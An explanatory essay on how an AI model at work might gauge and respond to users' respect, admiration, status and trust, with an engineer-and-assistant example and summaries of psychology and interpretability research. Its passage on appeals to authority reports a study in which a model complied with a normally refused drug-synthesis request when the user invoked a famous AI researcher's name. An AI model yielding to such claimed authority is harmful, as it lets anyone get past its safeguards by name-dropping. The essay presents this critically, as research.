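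The respectful reply gives her a fact to check, asks for one she may have that the assistant lacks, and says what follows in each case. It is no warmer than the curt reply, and it doesn't thank her, apologise or praise her experience. It works whatever her reason for refusing, because she can look at the drawing herself, answer without admitting a mistake, or say in one word that the wall is gone.

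How much more the assistant should soften the reply depends partly on her role and its own. But it could write these sentences to the best engineer in the firm or the worst, because none of them depends on an estimate of her ability. Suppose she then replies that the client dropped the wall last week. The assistant could now say that she was right to keep her figure, since the drawings were out of date. This praise would be appraisal respect, because she has earned it and the assistant would not have given it if the wall had still been there.

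## Admiration, warmth and competence

When the assistant tells the engineer that she was right to keep her figure, it approves of something she did. In *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins define admiration similarly, as approving of someone else's praiseworthy action. They treat emotions as short-lived reactions, so admiration in this sense is briefer than appraisal respect, a settled judgement of a person.

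Liking, gratitude and envy are easy to confuse with admiration. Liking is a reaction to someone's appealing qualities and needs no praiseworthy act, so the engineer may like a colleague because he is funny. Gratitude combines approval of an act with pleasure at a benefit to oneself. She admires him for catching a dangerous error in another team's drawings, and would also be grateful if the drawings were hers. Envy is displeasure at someone else's good fortune, so she can envy him a prize whether or not he deserved it. These differences matter when an assistant suggests whose example she might follow. She may well try his way of laying out a sheet if she admires his sheets, but she is unlikely to try it just because she finds him funny.

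### A formula for admiration

In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) wrote this definition in a formal logic as part of a plan for machines that learn good conduct by example. They follow the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who holds that people find out who is good by noticing whom they admire, and then study those people to learn what goodness consists of, much as people could point to water before anyone knew its chemistry.

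The logic can express what happens, when it happens and who believes what about it. In slightly simplified notation, a admires b's action α at time t exactly when

pleased(a, t′) and believes(a, t, [a ≠ b and t′ < t and b did α at t′ and value(b's α, t) > 0])

So a was pleased at some time t′, and a now believes four things: b is somebody else, t′ is in the past, b did α at that time, and b's doing it was good. An action is good if it has positive value. Each action starts some states of the world and ends others, and every state has a number for how good it is at each moment. The value of the action adds these up over all the moments until a chosen horizon:

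value = Σ (worth of the states it starts − worth of the states it ends)

Suppose a senior engineer finds a mistake in her own load sheet and reports it to the client. The client now knows about the mistake, but the project is no longer on schedule. If we invent numbers and say that the client's knowing is worth 3 a day and being on schedule is worth 1 a day, the report's value over three days is 3 × (3 − 1) = 6. An assistant that believes all this, and was pleased when she sent the report, admires her for it.

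Most of the formula describes what the assistant believes, so the assistant can be wrong. If she only claimed to have sent the report and the assistant believes her, it still admires her. This is sensible, since people also admire impostors until they learn the truth.

The clause about pleasure works less well, because it requires *a* to have been pleased at the time of the act but doesn't require the act to be the cause. This means our engineer can't admire a designer for a bridge he finished before she was born, yet she can admire a colleague for a helpful report because she was enjoying her lunch when he sent it. It would be better to require pleasure at the act itself, beginning whenever she learns of it.

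### Learning from the people it admires

Once a learner has admired someone at least n times, that person becomes an exemplar, someone worth imitating. The learner then looks for the exemplar's traits, each of which pairs a kind of situation with a kind of action. It finds a trait by comparing several cases and replacing whatever differs between them with a blank. For example, it sees that someone is honest when talking with Jack and when talking with Jill, and concludes that she is honest when talking with anyone. Govindarajulu and colleagues chose this method because people often learn how to behave from one or two examples, while many successful kinds of machine learning need a great many. After finding a trait, the learner adopts it and performs the action whenever the situation comes up.

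Suppose n is 2 and the senior engineer later tells a contractor about her mistake in a drawing he is working from. The assistant admires this too, so she becomes an exemplar. In both cases she told someone who was relying on her work about a mistake in it. The client and contractor differ, as do the sheet and drawing, so these become blanks. The assistant has learned to report its mistakes to whoever is relying on its work, and the next time it mixes up two units it will tell our engineer before she finds out. If its description of the two cases had left out that both people were relying on the work, it would have learned to announce its mistakes to anybody.

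Govindarajulu and colleagues ran one small simulation in which an agent watched a seller truthfully describe a new item as new and an old one as old. When somebody later asked the agent about an item, it answered accurately after 3.6 seconds of computing. But it had learned a trait narrower than honesty, which is to say what it believes to be true if it also believes that saying so does good. An assistant with this trait would mention the missing wall only if it expected the news to do more good than harm.

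The researchers also told the watching agent from the start that the seller was an exemplar, so the simulation tested how an agent learns from an exemplar but not how it finds one through admiration. The rule for finding one is flawed because it counts the moments when the learner admires someone rather than the separate acts it admires. A single good report could make the senior engineer an exemplar if the assistant kept approving of it for long enough.

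### A spiteful colleague, a brilliant cheat and the chief engineer

Suppose a colleague reports an error in a rival's sheet because he wants the rival sacked. The report makes the building safer, so it has positive value and the assistant admires him for it. Most people would be glad of the report but would hesitate to admire the man. They might also admire someone who runs into a burning site office to save a workmate and fails, but under the formula an attempt that achieves nothing earns no admiration.

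The logic has operators for desires and intentions, so a designer could add a clause requiring a to believe that b meant to do good. This would be worth doing because motives are a good guide to what someone will do next. The spiteful colleague, for example, will probably keep quiet about errors in his friends' sheets. Without the clause, the assistant might eventually detect that he reports only his rivals' errors, but by then it may already treat him as an exemplar and copy this pattern.

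Machines, like people, can also differ on whether an act is good. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) found that judgments about cooperating with someone who has a bad reputation varied between models and within the same model. A designer who had a language model supply the values could therefore get different exemplars from different models.

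A more difficult case is an engineer who solves problems brilliantly but signs certificates for tests that nobody ran. The formula handles each act correctly, so the assistant admires his solutions and not the certificates. But the exemplar rule never subtracts anything for bad acts, so enough good solutions make him an exemplar. The assistant then adopts any trait it believes he has, including his willingness to sign false certificates. Zagzebski's theory gives contempt a role alongside admiration and allows people to stop being exemplars, but the formal version includes neither idea. The simplest fix is for the assistant to copy only traits shown in the acts it admires. A cautious designer might exclude him as an exemplar altogether, because he may have faked some of his brilliant results too.

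Sometimes the exemplar behaves well but the learner has a different job. The chief engineer deserves praise for refusing to sign a poor drawing, but an assistant that copied her would start approving and refusing drawings, which it has no authority to do. The designer could prevent this by including the role of whoever is acting in the description of each situation. But every trait the assistant learned from her would then include the condition "the person acting is the chief engineer", which is never true of the assistant. It would therefore copy nothing from her, not even useful habits such as listing her doubts before she decides. A second exemplar in a different job would help, since any habit the two share probably doesn't depend on either job.

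### Warmth and competence

People form opinions of machines too, and psychologists have mostly studied these with the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues set out in 2002. According to this model, people judge others on warmth, which is whether they mean well, and on competence, which is whether they are able to act on their intentions. Each combination tends to draw a different emotion:

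| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| High warmth | Pity | Admiration |
| Low warmth | Contempt | Envy |

People see others as warm mostly when their interests align, so on this model people should admire a machine that is competent and seems to be on their side.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested how well judgements of warmth and competence predict which machines people want as partners. In their game, Coins, two players are each assigned a colour and collect coins of both colours in a small on-screen room. In the standard version, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The pair does best if each player takes only their own colour, though each can always gain a point by taking the nearest coin, whatever its colour.

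The researchers trained agents to maximise

U = (own points) × cos θ + (partner's points) × sin θ

At θ = 0° only the agent's own points count, so taking a partner's coin is worth +1 to it. At θ = 45° the agent's points and its partner's points each have a weight of about 0.71, so the same coin is worth 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × (−2) = −0.71, and the agent learns to leave it alone. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing half of its moves with random ones. The four resulting partners were each either selfish or considerate, and either steady or clumsy.

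In the first two studies, 101 and 99 people played three one-minute rounds with each of the four. They rated each partner's warmth and competence and said which partners they preferred. The second study raised every payoff by 2 points, so that nobody could lose any. In the third, 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The table shows how well three kinds of information predicted these preferences and choices, on a measure (R²) where 0 means no better than guessing and higher is better:

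| Prediction based on | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent it was | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| The person's score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

People's impressions predicted their choices best in every study, and adding them improved predictions that already included the score. Nearly all of this predictive power came from perceived warmth. In the third study, one more point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent again by 2.1, which would raise a 50% chance to about 68%. Perceived competence made no significant difference in that study, and in the first two, people slightly preferred partners who seemed less competent. The paper's main text says that competence still helped to predict choices in the third study once the analysis included the score, but the appendix reports no significant effect.

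The comparison with the score is less impressive than it looks, because the screen showed only the last three coins collected and no running total. People had to choose largely by how the round had felt, and they had just expressed that feeling in their ratings. Still, the agents' behaviour clearly affected people's choices, since the researchers assigned the agents at random.

Competence could count against a partner in this game because a skilful selfish player takes more of your coins, and people did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one. The analysis treated competence as having the same effect in warm and cold partners, so it couldn't test whether warmth and competence together produce a regard that neither produces alone. The agents also differed much more in perceived warmth than in perceived competence. In the first study, the considerate agents averaged 2.52 for warmth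 and the selfish ones 0.75, while the steady agents averaged 2.53 for competence and the clumsy ones 2.00.

Nobody asked the participants whether they admired their partners, and their comments suggest that many did not. One felt "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent. Others described considerate agents as easy to pick on, and one admitted to stealing an agent's coins and feeling bad about it. These reactions to considerate agents are closer to pity or guilt than to admiration. The study therefore supports a claim about which partners people want, but people can want a partner without admiring them or wishing to be like them.

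*Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) covered a wider range of systems than the same researchers' study the year before. In one game, 1,040 people decided how many of 10 tokens to give an AI partner, with each token worth five times as much to whoever received it. People gave more to partners they thought were warm. Perceived competence made no difference in the first round and a small difference in the second. In another of the researchers' studies, 30 people expected to feel no more gratitude to AI systems than to ordinary tools, yet they were more likely to be polite to the AI. An assistant should therefore be careful about treating politeness as evidence of regard.

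Studies of other games also suggest that people want more from a partner than a high score. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found that in Hanabi, a card game where partners share one score, the final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures such as how varied the agent's actions were. One participant in *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) preferred the agent that got out of the way when both were heading for the same target.

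### Chatbots as partners

A considerate agent in Coins gives up points to leave its partner's coins alone. A chatbot can seem warm just by choosing friendly words, and this may be one reason studies of chatbots get different results.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 that showed low, medium or high warmth and competence. Going from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while going from the least to the most warm raised it by only 0.6. How human the chatbot seemed depended more on its warmth than on its competence, which had no significant effect.

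This order of importance is the reverse of the one in Coins, probably because a partner in Coins can take what you want, so its intentions matter most. A chatbot explaining biology has little to gain at your expense, so its knowledge matters most. But the order isn't settled even for conversation, since *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier work in which warmth influenced trust in AI more strongly than competence did.

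Friendly words can also earn more regard than a machine deserves. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted financial adviser more, although its advice was worse. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people rated a chatbot that displayed emotionally supportive "thinking" as warmer than one that displayed none (4.71 versus 4.01 on average), but their ratings of competence and respect did not differ significantly. So a warm manner may make people like a chatbot without giving them any reason to admire it.

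The best evidence on how people choose between human and language-model partners comes from *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues. In their version of the trust game, a selector either keeps 10 points or gives them all to one of two candidates, who then has 30 and can return any number. Before choosing, the selector can ask the candidates a question and read their answers. Some candidates were people and others were GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

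When nobody knew which candidates were machines, GPT-4o returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for people. Yet selectors who gave their points away chose a person 53% of the time, which is no different from chance. They expected only about 13.7 points from the machines, and by the last round they overestimated people's returns by about 4 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors credited people with the machines' generous returns.

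People can admire someone for an act only if they believe that person did it. The selectors saw generous behaviour but gave some of the credit to the wrong candidates. Labels eventually helped. When Jiang and colleagues marked which candidates were machines, selectors avoided the machines at first but later chose them more often than they chose people. The fuller version of the study, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), reports the same pattern across three experiments with 975 people. The early avoidance also fits a large experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in which people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions, but not when they were unsure whether it did.

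Even the later preference for machines may not reflect admiration. GPT-4o's reliable generosity is a good reason to choose it as a partner, but people usually admire generosity more when the giver gives up something. A person who returns 19 points could have kept them, whereas GPT-4o has no use for the points.

### What admiration adds to a track record

A record of past performance is often enough for deciding whom to rely on, but it is less useful for deciding whom to learn from. Suppose a trainee asks the assistant whose load sheets to study. One colleague has made the fewest errors, mainly because he works on simple beams. Another has made a few more on much harder jobs, writes down every assumption, and has twice reported her own mistakes. The firm should probably give him the next simple beam, but the trainee would learn more from her. The assistant can explain why only if it has kept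 track of what she did as well as how often her figures were right.

A good example can also help in a disagreement. Our engineer admires a designer whose bridges she has studied. If he was known for going back to the drawings whenever two documents conflicted, the assistant could mention this when she refuses to look at the wall. She might follow his example even if she wouldn't take the same advice from a machine. To do this, the assistant needs to know whom she admires and for what, which it can't learn from its own ranking of engineers. It should still show her the drawing, because the designer's habits aren't evidence of whether this wall is there.

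A sceptic could object that "admiration" is only a flattering name for a ranking, just as "trust" was for the count of thanks. The agent that Govindarajulu and colleagues describe adds up good acts and compares the total with a threshold. They define a virtuous person as someone whom at least n agents treat as an exemplar, which sounds like a measure of popularity, or at best of prestige, the status people give to those they want to learn from. The clause about pleasure seems to distinguish admiration from a favourable score, but in a machine the designer has to supply the yes or no. If the designer enters "yes" for every good act, deleting the clause changes nothing. Finding an internal direction for "admiration" in a language model, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotion words, would not settle the question either.

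The sceptic is right about the total, but a ranking doesn't show why each person earned approval. Two colleagues can have the same total, one for admitting mistakes and the other for being patient with trainees. A machine that learns a different habit from each is using more than their ranking. This agent could do that because it infers traits from what people did.

The agent would fail a harder test, though. Suppose it learns that the man who reported his rival acted out of spite, but the consequences are the same. It would admire him as much as before, whereas most people would admire him less and be more careful about copying him. If a machine also admired him less and became more careful about what it copied, a ranking by results could not explain the change.

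## Status and deference

Status is how highly other people rank someone. People show that they rank someone highly by deferring, which means letting that person's views or wishes count for more than their own. The engineer could admire a designer nobody else has heard of, but her admiration alone wouldn't give him status. An assistant that knows only what the engineer thinks of a colleague therefore doesn't know his status, and it can't learn her own status by studying only her.

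In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two kinds of deference, prestige and dominance. Prestige is deference that people freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. They seek out that person's company, watch closely and copy, and according to their theory, people defer in this way in exchange for the chance to learn. Dominance is deference that someone compels by force or threat, and people who defer for this reason tend to keep their distance.

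Formal authority is a right to decide that comes with a post, and a person can have it without prestige or dominance. People may follow a department head whose judgement hardly anyone rates, and whom nobody fears, because somebody has to make the decisions. A good way to tell the three apart is to ask what would end the deference. An engineer admired for famous calculations loses prestige when colleagues discover that someone else did them, a bully loses dominance when he can no longer hurt anyone, and a department head loses authority when he changes jobs.

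High status doesn't guarantee that someone knows the facts of a particular case. A trainee who spoke to the client this morning may be the only person in the office who knows that a wall has been removed, while the head of department still has the authority to issue the drawings. An AI assistant therefore has to distinguish who is likely to be right from who is entitled to decide. It should use the trainee's news to update what it believes about the wall and follow the head's decision on actions such as sending out the drawings, though that decision can't change the load on a beam in the building.

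Prestige is better evidence of skill than authority is, because people usually give prestige to those who are skilled. But newcomers often can't judge skill themselves, and Henrich and Gil-White argue that newcomers look at whom others defer to. If everyone in an office does this, someone can keep a reputation after losing the skill that earned it.

### Senior and junior models

Rank can affect who defers to whom even when it has nothing to do with the task. In a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, pairs of enlisted Air Force personnel judged whether ambiguous rectangles contained more black or more white. Each person believed that one of the pair was an officer. After seeing each other's answers, people deferred more often to a partner they thought outranked them. Berger's theory is that people form expectations about how much each member of a group will contribute.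 They give those they expect more from more chances to speak and judge what they say more favorably, which then seems to confirm the expectation.

In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted this experiment for pairs of language models. Each model read the same film review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). It was then told about its partner, shown both models' ratings and asked for a final rating. The instructions said that considering the partner's judgement was legitimate and valuable. A model counted as deferring if its final rating moved towards its partner's first rating by more than 0.01.

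Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Others paired it with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker one. In some conditions, the prompts called one model the senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee. Each row of the table covers about 500 reviews:

| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
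| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, then GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Between equally capable copies, the junior label raised deference from 44.1% to 59.2%. Barkett measures the size of this effect with Cohen's h, a standard way to compare two proportions:

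h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The effect size here (h) is 0.30, which is modest by the convention that 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The senior label had a slightly larger effect on the other copy (h = 0.39). In the mixed pairs, the stronger model's deference fell from 75.7% to 37.1% when its rank matched its ability, while the weaker model's hardly changed. When rank and ability conflicted, both models deferred about 75% of the time, much as they did without any labels.

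Barkett concludes that ability outweighs status, and suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative ability. The evidence for this is weak. With equal labels, the stronger model deferred almost as often as the weaker one, so there was hardly any hierarchy for ability to explain. The prompts also don't appear to identify the partner model, and each model's only evidence of its partner's ability was a single rating.

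A simpler explanation for the high rates in the mixed pairs is that a model can move towards its partner only when they disagree, and two copies of the same model probably disagree less often. Suppose that the copies differ on 56% of reviews and that each defers in 78% of those cases. Each would then defer on 0.56 × 0.78 = 44% of all reviews, despite being no less likely than the mixed pair to defer when they disagree. However, disagreement gives both members of a pair the same chance to defer, so it can't explain why the senior copy deferred 35 percentage points less often than the junior one. That result is therefore much more reliable than the comparison between kinds of pair.

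The reversal may also have failed because GPT-3.5-turbo ignores seniority labels whoever its partner is. It deferred at about the same rate whether it was labelled junior or senior. The study could have tested this explanation by pairing two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo, but it didn't.

The wording of the labels also matters. In a pilot, Barkett told the models about each other's credentials and expertise, and the gap between them was only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The 35-point gap appeared once the prompts named a leader and stated whose judgement took precedence. Barkett interprets this as the models following instructions rather than responding to social standing, which seems right. A model that defers because its prompt puts someone else in charge is recognising something like authority, and it can do that without judging the other model to be competent.

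These results are about deference between models over film reviews, and they can't show how an assistant treats a person who claims to be senior. Each pair interacted only once, both models are old, and their training data probably included descriptions of the 1972 experiment. The results also measure how often the models gave way, not whether giving way made their ratings more accurate.

### When a user claims rank

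In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models reliably drifted towards an opinion the user stated, but that also claiming expertise made hardly any difference. The models didn't seem to encode the claimed authority internally. Okamoto and Sarti, by contrast, could read a partner's expertise from a model's activations when the partner never stated it. Models may therefore learn more about people's expertise from how they talk than from what they say about themselves, but this is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and methods.

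Tone can also mislead about status. "No, the figure stands" sounds senior, but a nervous trainee could easily write it. Barkett cites research by Alison Fragale, who found that assertive speakers tend to gain status in groups whose members need little coordination, while tentative speakers gain more where members must coordinate closely.

Appeals to authority had a much larger effect in *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for help with requests it tends to refuse, including how to make lidocaine, a regulated drug. When the user said that a man who knew nothing about AI had promised the model would help, it complied about 5% of the time. This rose to about 95% when the user attributed the promise to Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer.

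The model should have treated these two messages alike even if the claim about Ng was true. Ng knows a great deal about AI, but that doesn't entitle him to decide who gets instructions for making drugs. The model seems to have treated prestige as authority, or to have been more likely to comply when a message included a famous name.

In Barkett's pilot and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, credentials had little effect, while statements about whose word counts or who had approved a request had a large one. Three studies with different tasks can't establish a general rule, but this pattern would be a problem for an assistant at work, because expertise is real evidence about things the assistant can't check, such as whether builders usually follow a certain detail on site, whereas anyone can type a claim of authority. A firm can avoid relying on such claims by giving the assistant a list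 of who may approve what. A message that begins "As head of structures" would then affect permissions only if the head of structures sent it.

The assistant can add up a column and check the arithmetic itself without a list, so nobody's rank should affect the total it reports.

### Role as well as rank

Even a verified rank doesn't determine how to behave. A teacher who notices a load missing from a student's engineering exercise may keep quiet and let the student look for it. A manager also outranks an employee, but would seem manipulative if they kept quiet about the same mistake when the drawings were due out that afternoon. A friend who noticed it would have no rank over the person who made the mistake, and might be more concerned about how they took the news.

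Reinecke and colleagues describe these differences with a model that Brian Earp, a co-author, had earlier developed with others. The model profiles each kind of relationship by four functions that people may expect it to serve or avoid. Care means helping without expecting anything in return. Transaction means keeping track of benefits so that the exchange is fair. Hierarchy means that one person has authority over the other, and mating covers sex and finding or keeping a partner.

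In a representative American sample, people expected siblings to show each other a lot of care, with little transaction or hierarchy, and strongly rejected mating between them. They expected less care, and more transaction and hierarchy, between a boss and an employee. These expectations predicted other people's judgments of particular acts within each relationship better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or how much the two people depended on each other did.

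An assistant may have several roles in the same office. Suppose a trainee shows it a practice calculation that omits the load from a wall. The assistant can reasonably say that one load is missing and leave the trainee to find it. If the same calculation were for a real building, the assistant should say which wall was left out. The trainee's rank is the same in both cases, so a model of the trainee that included only rank would lead the assistant to give the same reply both times.

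It isn't clear how far the four functions apply to machines. Reinecke and colleagues assume that AI systems won't be sentient in the foreseeable future, which makes it hard to say what caring for one would involve. Transaction is complicated because what a user gives the system may benefit the company behind it. People may also react inconsistently, as there is evidence that they can act as if an AI wants money while saying it doesn't.

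The researchers propose asking people how far an AI in a given role, such as assistant, teacher or friend, should serve each function. They would then test whether the answers predict how other people judge the AI's conduct. They also suggest giving AI systems different roles and measuring what changes, to find out whether the systems respond to their roles at all.

Knowing what people expect would not tell a designer what the assistant ought to do, which Reinecke and colleagues treat as a separate, ethical question. In some firms, for example, juniors never contradict seniors. An assistant that learned this norm and classified itself as a junior would not mention the wall.

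### Other people's opinions

Status depends on people outside the conversation, so working with an assistant can change how colleagues see an engineer. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker tested a related effect on trust in *Psychological Reactions to Subordinates' LLM Use at Work*, in the December 2026 issue of *The Leadership Quarterly*. People Matters' *Employees who use ChatGPT may be trusted less by managers* reports that they ran five experiments with real payoffs and a field study.

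HealthDay (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised workers hired to write social media posts. The supervisors knew whether each worker had used AI, and could accept the worker's report of how long the job had taken or ask for verification. They trusted 68% of the workers who had done the job unaided, but only 24% of those who had used AI.

Trust here means believing a worker's report of their hours, and AGI's *Lavoro* (2026) points out that the supervisors were not judging the quality of the work. Some suspicion might be reasonable, because a worker who finishes a post in five minutes with ChatGPT has more room to claim it took an hour. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the penalty shrank a great deal when the organisation encouraged AI use, and encouragement doesn't make hours harder to exaggerate. People Matters reports that the remaining penalty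 was not statistically significant, and HealthDay reports that it was not eliminated. These can both be true, since a small effect can fail to reach significance.

Supervisors penalised AI users about as much when the organisation had no AI policy as when it banned AI. Neither the supervisors' own experience with AI nor the importance of the task consistently reduced the penalty. Lower trust also went with lower ratings of performance and suitability for promotion, so losing trust can also lower a person's standing. In the field study, academic supervisors had less trust in graduate students who used language models more widely. This is harder to interpret, because struggling students may turn to AI more often.

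Other studies also point to this penalty. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants in which people who admitted using AI were trusted less. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* covers four more experiments with over 4,400 participants. Jessica Reif, who led them, became interested in the subject after employees told her they hesitated to use AI because of the social dynamics, not its output.

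Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 participants could spend some of their own money to reduce what others had earned on an earlier task. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied entirely on a language model.

Higher rank doesn't protect supervisors from seeming insincere when they rely heavily on AI to write messages. SciTechDaily's *How AI's "Perfect" Emails Can Backfire With Your Team* describes a survey of 1,100 professionals, who judged congratulatory messages written with different amounts of AI help. When the help was light, 83% thought a supervisor was sincere, compared with only 40% to 52% when it was heavy. The respondents judged their own use of AI more leniently.

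So when the engineer refuses a correction in front of two junior colleagues, she may stand to lose status as well as the argument. They would see that she had made a mistake, that a machine had caught it, and that she uses one. An assistant that models only her and itself would miss this. Sending her the correction privately would help keep the mistake, and the machine's part in catching it, from her colleagues, and would do no harm if nobody else is about to act on the figure.

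The assistant shouldn't go further and help her hide its involvement from people entitled to know. Meyers and colleagues warn that the trust penalty may already lead employees to hide their use of AI. A clear policy from the firm would probably help her standing more than any tactful wording from the assistant.

### The same objection from a junior and a senior

Suppose two engineers send the assistant the same four-word message about the same beam. One joined the firm in the spring, while the other has thirty years' experience and signs off the calculations.

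The assistant may reasonably give the senior engineer's word more weight. With invented numbers, say it starts with a 10% chance that the client has dropped the wall, and either engineer would write "No, the figure stands" 90% of the time if that were so. If the wall is still there, the senior would wrongly write it 5% of the time and the junior 30%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the wall has gone is then

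senior: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%

junior: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.30) = 25%

These estimates are far apart, but both are well below the 99% certainty the assistant needs before taking anyone's word about the wall, so it should ask either engineer. The senior would have to insist wrongly only about once in a thousand times to make the assistant that sure. On a minor item with a 50% threshold, the assistant could take the senior's word and ask the junior.

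Seniority is only a proxy here for how often someone is wrong. Once the assistant has seen either engineer's record on similar questions, it should use that record, in line with appraisal respect. Specific knowledge can count for more than either seniority or track record. If the junior engineer adds, "I was at the meeting when the client dropped it", that is much better evidence than the senior engineer's thirty years of experience with no reason given.

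The assistant may also explain more to the junior, who may need to hear why a partition wall counts towards the load, whereas the senior would find this tedious. It may soften its wording more for the senior, as Brown and Levinson's formula predicts people will when the listener has more power. But both engineers should get the same warning. If the softening turns it into a remark about how easy walls are to overlook, the senior gets a worse warning because of her rank.

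The two cases differ most if the engineer still insists and gives no reason. The senior has the right to decide what goes into the sheet, so the assistant shouldn't quietly add the wall after she has told it not to. It can leave her total as it is and note beside it that the figure assumes the wall has been removed. The junior's sheet should carry the same note, but the sheet then goes to whoever signs it off, and the assistant shouldn't treat the junior's insistence as approval. Neither engineer can authorise the assistant to tell the client that it checked the total against the drawings and found no discrepancy.

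An experimenter could test an assistant on this case by swapping the two engineers' ranks while keeping the drawings and the message the same. The reply's tone, length and next step could reasonably change. But if the reported load changes, or the reply no longer mentions the wall, the assistant is letting rank affect how it reports the drawings. In a second version, the engineer who attended the client meeting and brings news from it could be the junior in half the trials and the senior in the other half. An assistant that distinguishes knowledge from authority would believe whichever engineer had attended, and would still wait for the senior to sign.

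## What language models encode about the people they talk to

A firm can give its assistant a list of who may approve what, and the designers of the table-clearing robot gave it a number for its partner's trust. A language model isn't given a number for how the engineer regards it, so if it estimates this, it learned to do so from text. Researchers have to look for the estimate in the model's activations.

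### Age, education and expertise

Researchers have had some success finding how models represent basic facts about users. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues probed a chat model for its representation of the user, including education and income. As Sofroniew and colleagues describe this work, researchers can both read this representation and alter it, which changes how the system behaves.

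High probe scores for such attributes are weak evidence that a model represents them, since Garg found that a classifier that sees only short runs of the text does almost as well. Changes in the model's behavior when researchers alter its representation of the user are better evidence, though the model may use that representation less in ordinary conversation. Garg's objection applies less to Okamoto and Sarti's probe for expertise, because the speakers in their dialogues never stated their expertise.

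An attitude such as trust is harder to probe for than an attribute such as education. The engineer's education is the same whoever she talks to, and it stays the same throughout the conversation. Her trust is specific to this assistant, and it may have dropped sharply when the assistant mixed up two units. The output of a probe for her trust would have to change during the conversation while her age, job and way of writing stayed the same. The directions that Lasnier and colleagues found don't help here, because they concern how much the model trusts its user.

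### From emotions to attitudes

Emotions do change during a conversation, and Sofroniew and colleagues studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents them. Someone could use their results to argue that the model represents how its user regards it:

1. The model represents emotions, and does more than react to emotional words.
2. It keeps its partner's emotions apart from its own.
3. The partner's trust, respect or admiration is among these emotions, or the model can work it out from them.
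4. The model still has this information later in the conversation, when it matters.
5. The model uses it in replying.

The evidence that the model represents emotions is good. The argument is weakest where it moves from emotions to attitudes.

### Extracting an emotion

The model wrote 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. It was told not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey anger through something like a character putting a mug down so hard that it shatters. Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations in each story from the 50th token (a word or part of one) onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.

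Sofroniew and colleagues calculated each emotion's direction, or vector, by taking the model's average activations over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average over all the emotions. This removes what the stories have in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model had only two activations, which average (5, 1) over the calm stories, (5, 9) over the angry ones and (5, 2) over the sad ones. The overall average is (5, 4), and subtracting it leaves (0, −3) for calm, (0, 5) for angry and (0, −2) for sad. The first activation, which may only reflect that the text is a story, is now zero for all three. They also removed the main patterns they found in emotionally neutral dialogues. On new text, they measured how far the model's activations pointed along the vector.

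They checked the vectors in several ways besides the painkiller test. On a large collection of ordinary documents, each vector's readings were highest on passages that illustrated its emotion. Each vector also tended to make related words more likely as the model's next word, such as "conscience" and "shame" for the "guilty" vector. The readings also matched the emotions implied but not named in twelve messages, including one from a user whose coworker had won a promotion with the user's work.

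Negation is a harder test, and the truth probes that Yetman describes failed it. In the model's early layers, the reading for an emotion rises in much the same way whether a user is feeling it or says they are not. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version falls almost to zero, which would not happen if it only detected emotional words.

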